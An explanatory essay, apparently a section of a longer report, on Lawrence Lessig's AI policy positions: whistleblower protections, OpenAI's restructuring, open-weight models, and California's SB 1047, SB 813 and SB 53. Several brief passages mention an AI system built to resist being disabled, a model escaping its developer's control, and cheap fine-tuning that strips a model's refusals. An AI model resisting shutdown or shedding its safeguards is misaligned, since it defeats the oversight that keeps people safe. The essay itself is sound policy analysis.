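By November 2024 Lessig was calling it naive to expect AI companies to police themselves. "We need regulation," he told Bloomberg Tax. Newsom had by then vetoed SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections. OpenAI had published a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, but AIWI warns that the policy's protections may not be legally binding. In a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, only Anthropic got full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related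 whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law that had let it propose the agreements, and that any other AI company could still try the same. Two measures address this. Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, in September 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The table draws on Bullock and Arnold and on Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

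| | Open letter | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Request to companies | California law | Federal bill |
| Who may speak | Current and former employees | California employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors, at any company |
| What they may report | Any concern about risk | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
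| Whom they may tell | Board, regulators, an independent body or the public | Certain federal officials, the state attorney general and certain colleagues | Government officials or people inside the company |
| Contracts that forbid it | Companies should drop them | Cannot override the protection | Cannot override the protection |

Both measures partly close the gap the signers identified by protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law. Neither gives employees a general right to warn the public. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, or reports about highly speculative future harms. That limit protects trade secrets but makes the bill much narrower than the letter. The SEC's experience suggests that confidential reports can still be valuable. The agency has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers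 since 2012, in an industry that governments already regulate closely.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, and must arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes, which would probably not meet this definition but would count as a danger to public health under the federal bill. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would cover a forecaster like Kokotajlo, whose job was not to manage safety incidents. But SB 53 does help with the problem Hilton described, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A covered employee who reports that the company ignored its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law.

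The federal bill would let whistleblowers take their claims to open court despite an arbitration clause, and could give them double back pay. It was still before Congress when AIWI updated its account in 2026.

### Control of OpenAI

In 2025 Lessig addressed who should control OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit governed. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In terms of Lessig's "analog AI", this structure was an attempt to give a corporation an objective other than profit. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that its critics thought would end the nonprofit's control.

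On 11 April 2025 Lessig asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported the former employees' argument that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company.

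One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration accusing Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also insincere about the OpenAI charter, in which the company had promised to put safety first and avoid a dangerous race to AGI. He called the charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. The declaration is good evidence of why Markov lost trust in Altman, but it doesn't show what Altman intended. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. He also told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

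OpenAI replied that its nonprofit wasn't "going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI noted that Anthropic, where some of the former employees worked, had the same structure. The comparison didn't answer the main objection, because Anthropic was not founded as a charity and so had no charitable control to give up.

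On 23 April Lessig signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signers. They argued that the nonprofit owed a special duty to the public, its beneficiary, and would violate that duty if it gave up control over AGI. They said that even a fair price for its assets could not replace the power to decide how OpenAI developed AGI. They also warned that the two attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public. Lessig made this case through the filing and the letter, and neither of Goldman's articles quotes him.

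The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could consider the former employees' brief only if she accepted it. In March 2025 she had refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she ruled that Musk's claims should go to a jury. A later Lawfare discussion ended with the question of whether any of OpenAI's legal problems could change its course before an expected stock market listing at a valuation of about $1 trillion.

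OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, after negotiating with both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. "Not For Private Gain" had asked for the nonprofit to retain control, and formally it did. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overseeing themselves.

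## Why did an advocate of open software back SB 1047 and warn against open-weight models?

Lessig founded Creative Commons and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation, yet in mid-2024 he told Transformer that open-weight models are dangerous in a way other software is not. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to fix a fault or switch the model off, which OpenAI keeps by running its models on its own servers. Lessig compared releasing an open-weight model to giving away a bomb that perhaps nobody can defuse.

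Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove those refusals with further training. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher at Answer.AI, gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Another team retrained it in about 0.03% of the original training time, and it then described the mass detention of Uyghurs. If cost is proportional to training time, a similar change to a $100 million model would cost about $30,000. Howard thinks such changes can be useful. The same method can also remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

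Lessig told Transformer that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, though future ones might. He was particularly worried that someone would deploy a system instructed to protect itself against anyone trying to disable it. He also accepted that poorer countries would get AI only through open projects. He said he might stop worrying if there were on-chip kill switches for dangerous models, ways to stop users from removing a model's safeguards, and better methods of controlling AI, none of which existed yet.

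In The Economist that July, Lessig weighed what people can learn from a model's weights against the misuse that a highly capable model makes possible. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great," he wrote, in a passage the Berkman Klein Center quotes. According to a reader's summary, *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig* (Pedro, 2024), he would let anyone have the source code, the training data and the code that runs the model, but would put significant restrictions on the weights.

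Meta does almost the reverse of what Lessig proposes. It publishes the weights of its Llama models but keeps the training data private, so outsiders can adjust Llama but can't retrain it from scratch, as Lawfare points out. Under Lessig's scheme, a student could study how a model was made, but only an organisation that could afford to train the model could use it. That would do little for the poorer countries he had in mind, unless the restrictions applied only to the most capable models and left older ones freely available.

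### The case for openness

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "the future has to be open source". Supporters of this view point to software such as Linux, which became more secure because anyone could inspect the code and repair it. Lessig told Transformer that this was "an obviously fallacious argument" when applied to AI. He said that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear annihilation by giving every country a bomb, and that believing in Linux didn't commit him to opening every risk to the world.

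The nuclear comparison works best for biological weapons. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, programmers publish a fix and users install it. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the weakness is in the human body, which no software update can fix. In one respect weights are harder to control than warheads, because a government can count and guard warheads but can't recall a file that people have copied.

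The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for cyberattacks. A model that finds a security hole for an attacker can find the same hole for a defender, who may repair it first. A nuclear bomb gives its owner no such help, and it has almost no peaceful use, whereas most people use AI models for ordinary work. Because making a weapon takes physical materials as well as knowledge, two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), argued that the government should control the tools and materials for making weapons rather than the models.

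Howard would regulate deployment but not release. Release means giving someone the weights and code, while deployment means running them in a system that affects the world, such as ChatGPT. He argues that weights are only a list of numbers, so harm can begin only when someone deploys them. Regulating deployment is a sensible way to deal with a bank or a police force, which a regulator can find and inspect, but it helps much less against a criminal who runs a private copy and already intends to break the law.

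A better argument for openness concerns power. In his earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard recommends regulating high-risk uses of AI. He also warns that if AI does become powerful enough to threaten a catastrophe, restricting the models could produce an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones. But he fears "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control.

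This objection is especially difficult for Lessig because he believes American democracy cannot control its corporations, and keeping weights closed leaves the most capable models with a few of them. His position therefore depends on a law that makes those companies behave, and in August 2024 he thought California was about to pass one.

### What SB 1047 required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to very few models. Until 2027, it applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

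The bill aimed to prevent critical harm, which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

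A model did not count as the cause if it only gave out information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, a developer had to take several steps before training a covered model: secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing the tests and safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol, with secrets removed, and follow it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. The bill also required an outside audit every year from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

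If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected staff who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Lessig's clients had asked for that kind of protection in June, but they also wanted to be able to warn the public.

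In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, an article for The Nation, Lessig (2024) called SB 1047 "a protocol bill". Companies would choose their own safety procedures, and the law would require them to follow those procedures. He thought companies opposed the bill because they wanted safety to remain optional.

### Disputes over the bill's text

Lessig's article replied to members of Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote on 7 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Two other prominent critics attacked an earlier draft of the bill: Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly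 100 AI developers, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

Some of their complaints were soon out of date. Ng and Andreessen Horowitz both objected to making developers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and to a proposed Frontier Model Division with power to change the rules. According to Bustamante, Wiener removed both provisions in mid-August, although a new board would still have approved changes to the thresholds.

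Lofgren objected to the bill's shutdown requirement, writing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Andreessen Horowitz read the draft as requiring a shutdown switch even for models outside the developer's control. The final text supports Lessig's side on this point, because the requirement covers only training and the copies a developer controls. A company that had downloaded the weights could keep using the model. Lessig compared the requirement to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. However, the same limit means the rule would not have addressed the danger he described to Transformer, a model that is already on other people's computers.

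Lofgren said the bill would make a developer liable when someone else misused its model, and that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models. Lessig replied, "Wrong." He was right that misuse alone created no liability, because the attorney general would have to show that the developer had broken a duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But this duty extended to altered copies, and the developer's tests had to consider how people might alter the model. An attack by a stranger could therefore lead to a case against the developer.

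Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper safety tests might still be held liable for someone else's changes. That developer would have had a good defense, since a court would consider how thorough its safety protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies. The result is harder to predict if a user can remove a model's safeguards for $30,000. Someone who spent so little would not count as a new developer under the bill. A court might also have had to decide whether a cheaply fine-tuned model counted as an altered copy at all, since the bill's definition, read literally, included one only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million.

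Lessig wrote, incorrectly, that nothing in SB 1047 would restrict access to models. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. If a model was dangerous enough and its safeguards were easy to remove, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights. Lessig would have done better to defend this restriction than to deny it, since it was consistent with what he had argued in The Economist a month earlier.

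SB 1047 only required companies to consider official guidance, though Lofgren said it made them follow guidance that didn't exist yet. She had a better point about the tests. If experts have not agreed how to measure whether a model could cause critical harm, a company can't easily know what reasonable care requires. Ng worried that a jury might decide years later that safeguards chosen in good faith had been unreasonable. Lessig answered, correctly, that everyone else already has a duty to take reasonable care. But a carmaker can look at decades of court decisions, and an AI developer would have had almost none.

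Lofgren called SB 1047 heavily skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In a joint letter, NetChoice and seven other groups (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Lessig replied that rejecting the bill for neglecting other problems was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it didn't deal with floods. He added that SB 1047's purpose was to act before anyone died, and that the companies themselves said their models might soon pose such risks. He was right that a lack of past disasters is a poor reason to wait, but the bill's wording could not establish how likely future disasters were or how much an audited protocol would reduce the danger.

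### The "bare minimum" letter and the veto

On 7 August Lessig had supported the bill alongside the three researchers who endorsed the right-to-warn letter. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that companies would not need a licence or permission to train a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be automatically liable after a catastrophe. They said sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

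They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This overlooks the cost of audits and legal advice, which companies would have to pay for even if nothing went wrong. Their reply on start-ups, that few could spend $100 million on training one model, was stronger. Andreessen Horowitz said that several companies it funded had raised more than that to train their models, so the bill would have covered some start-ups, but those were not small businesses.

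Lessig seems never to have been pressed on the bill in a published interview. In a short email to TIME, he said California was the best place to take an early lead because so many of the top AI companies were there. In September he joined other academics in calling the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

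The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting, and that it was not grounded in empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

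In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener responded that Newsom was saying the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. Those complaints call for different remedies, but Newsom was right that the bill had a gap for smaller models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have changed only with inflation, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have remained outside the law.

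### After the veto

In April 2025 Lessig joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in signing a letter, published by Fathom (2025), that supported a very different California bill, SB 813. Under the bill, the attorney general would accredit independent bodies of experts and leaders from civil society and industry, and these bodies would write AI safety standards. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get certain legal protections.

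| | SB 1047 | SB 813 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | Under consideration in April 2025 | Signed in September 2025 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models above the cost and computing thresholds | Developers who opt in | Mainly AI companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must do | Take reasonable care, follow a safety protocol and undergo audits | Meet standards set by accredited independent bodies | Publish and follow their safety protocols |
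| Legal effect | The state can sue over a breach of these duties | Participants gain legal protections | No liability for catastrophic harm |

In The Nation, Lessig had criticized companies for wanting safety to be optional, but SB 813 made it optional. The bill offered legal protection to developers that joined, so a developer might join because it feared lawsuits. Expert bodies can revise their standards faster than a legislature can, an advantage that partly addresses Lofgren's complaint about missing tests. But industry leaders would help write the standards, and Lessig has spent years warning about institutions that depend on the businesses they are supposed to judge. The letter says its signers may disagree about other policies, so his signature doesn't prove that he had come to prefer voluntary rules.

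SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection and its requirements that large developers disclose and follow their safety protocols and report safety incidents. TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed* calls the result "transparency without liability". TechCrunch's *Why California's SB 53 might provide a meaningful check* (2025) describes the new law as narrower and aimed at big companies. SB 53 therefore does much less about open weights. A company can apparently release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own published protocol.

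That autumn Lessig and Jack Goldsmith, a national security scholar, taught a Harvard course called Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. The course was about whether current and future laws could cope with AI, including a "runaway threat", according to the Berkman Klein Center. In *We don't know what the risks are*, Lessig told Harvard Law Today that people need to know how to keep AI a technology "that we don't lose control of". His focus had moved from what a company must do before releasing a model to what a government could lawfully do in an emergency.

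### Restricting the strongest models

Lessig's warning in 2024 was about future models. By 2026, even some closed models were being released in stages. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from that year, describes an emerging norm in which models such as Mythos and Sol are evaluated first, then made available to trusted institutions before the public. That caution fits Lessig's forecast that later models would be more dangerous, but it doesn't show that open-weight models had become more dangerous.

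A state law like SB 1047 might not have kept dangerous weights from spreading. Lofgren and Eshoo warned in 2024 that California could not stop people from publishing models elsewhere and making them available there online. That June, Howard named two Chinese models and Meta's Llama 3 as the top open models, and thought the Chinese ones were generally stronger. A California law would probably have restricted Meta more than a Chinese developer.

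The Economist argues that restricting access to several generations of the strongest models would give great power to the few people who had them, and cause chaos when everyone else finally got them. It prefers staggered release with more formal rules. Defenders could use the delay to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model, but only until someone published the weights of a comparable one.
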